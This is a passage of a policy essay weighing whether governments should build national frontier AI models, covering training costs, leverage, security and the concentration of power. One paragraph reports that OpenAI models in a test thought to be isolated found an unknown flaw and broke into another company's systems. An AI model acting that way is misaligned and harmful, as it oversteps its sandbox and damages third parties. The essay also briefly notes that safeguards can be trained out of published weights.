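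However, a national model would probably be no better than K3. With a tenth of the leaders' training compute, it would be about eight months behind them, while the best open-weight models are about four months behind. A national model therefore adds protection only if it beats open-weight models or if companies stop releasing them, which is a realistic possibility. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and an ally under pressure to follow could lose both options.

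Another reason for a country to have its own model is bargaining power, because it can then refuse bad terms. Europe, though a US ally, built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, for a similar reason: the United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and can still deny it in a crisis. But Galileo's satellites last more than a decade, while a frontier model can fall behind within months. Some countries, such as the Netherlands with ASML and South Korea with its memory chips, also have cheaper forms of leverage.

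Armed forces and intelligence services need to use secret data with a model that nobody has tampered with. Running an open-weight model on domestic chips protects the data, but only training from scratch on known data greatly reduces the risk of hidden flaws. The model does not have to be at the frontier, though, and one the size of Apertus or Mistral Large 4 would cost far less to train.

The main argument against ownership is that the cost recurs. Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of the final run alone would rise from $192 million to $2.7 billion in three years for a government keeping the same place at the frontier. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that growth has been slower lately, but a government would still need new chips about every four years and a new model much more often.

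The $0.85–2 billion needed to develop one frontier model could instead pay for roughly 8 to 18 years of AI service for ten million people. That service could run on 4,700 H100s, which cost $113 million a year at October's price. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic weaknesses, so a country with little money gets more protection from fixing these weaknesses than from training a model.

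Supporters can reply that a national model is insurance, which can be worth buying even if the loss never happens. Suppose a year without frontier models would cost a country $20 billion, and a national model would prevent a quarter of that loss beyond what free models could prevent. Spending $1 billion a year would then be worthwhile if the chance of such a year were above 20%. These figures are illustrative, and the most important is the share of the loss that only a national model would prevent. That share is close to zero while developers keep releasing good open-weight models, and it would rise quickly if they stopped.

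For most governments, this favours keeping a copy of a model's weights, enough chips to run it and a team that has trained a smaller model. A few, such as France and South Korea, already have developers that could attempt a frontier-scale training run, and for them the extra cost is much easier to justify.

### More developers or more concentrated power

National frontier projects would also make AI development harder to oversee and secure. Belfield argues that governments can realistically oversee frontier training because only five to ten companies matter. Each new developer adds an organisation for regulators to watch and a set of model weights that could be stolen. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had security good enough to reliably stop criminal groups or dishonest employees, and a new national laboratory would start with less experience.

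Even experienced laboratories make serious mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had found a previously unknown flaw and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test that OpenAI thought was isolated.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry that a closer race would push democracies to cut corners on safety. A laboratory eight months behind the leaders probably adds little to that pressure. But it can still do harm by publishing its model's weights, because other people can train the safeguards out and the laboratory can't take the weights back.

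But having few developers concentrates power. The June 2026 order let one government decide who worldwide could use two of the strongest models. Belfield accepts that an allied project could reduce perhaps four leading projects to one, and that it would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts to prevent misuse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a deeper danger, that AI could make rulers less dependent on workers and soldiers, whose ability to refuse cooperation has historically limited what governments can do. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and other companies warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Their point is sound, although many of them profit from open models.

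More national models would not necessarily spread power to more people. An authoritarian government with its own model could use it to watch its citizens more closely, with no foreign supplier to object. Independent testing is a more direct check on developers, and a country can do it without training its own model. Britain controls no frontier laboratory, but its AI Security Institute helped test both Kimi K3 and the leading American models.
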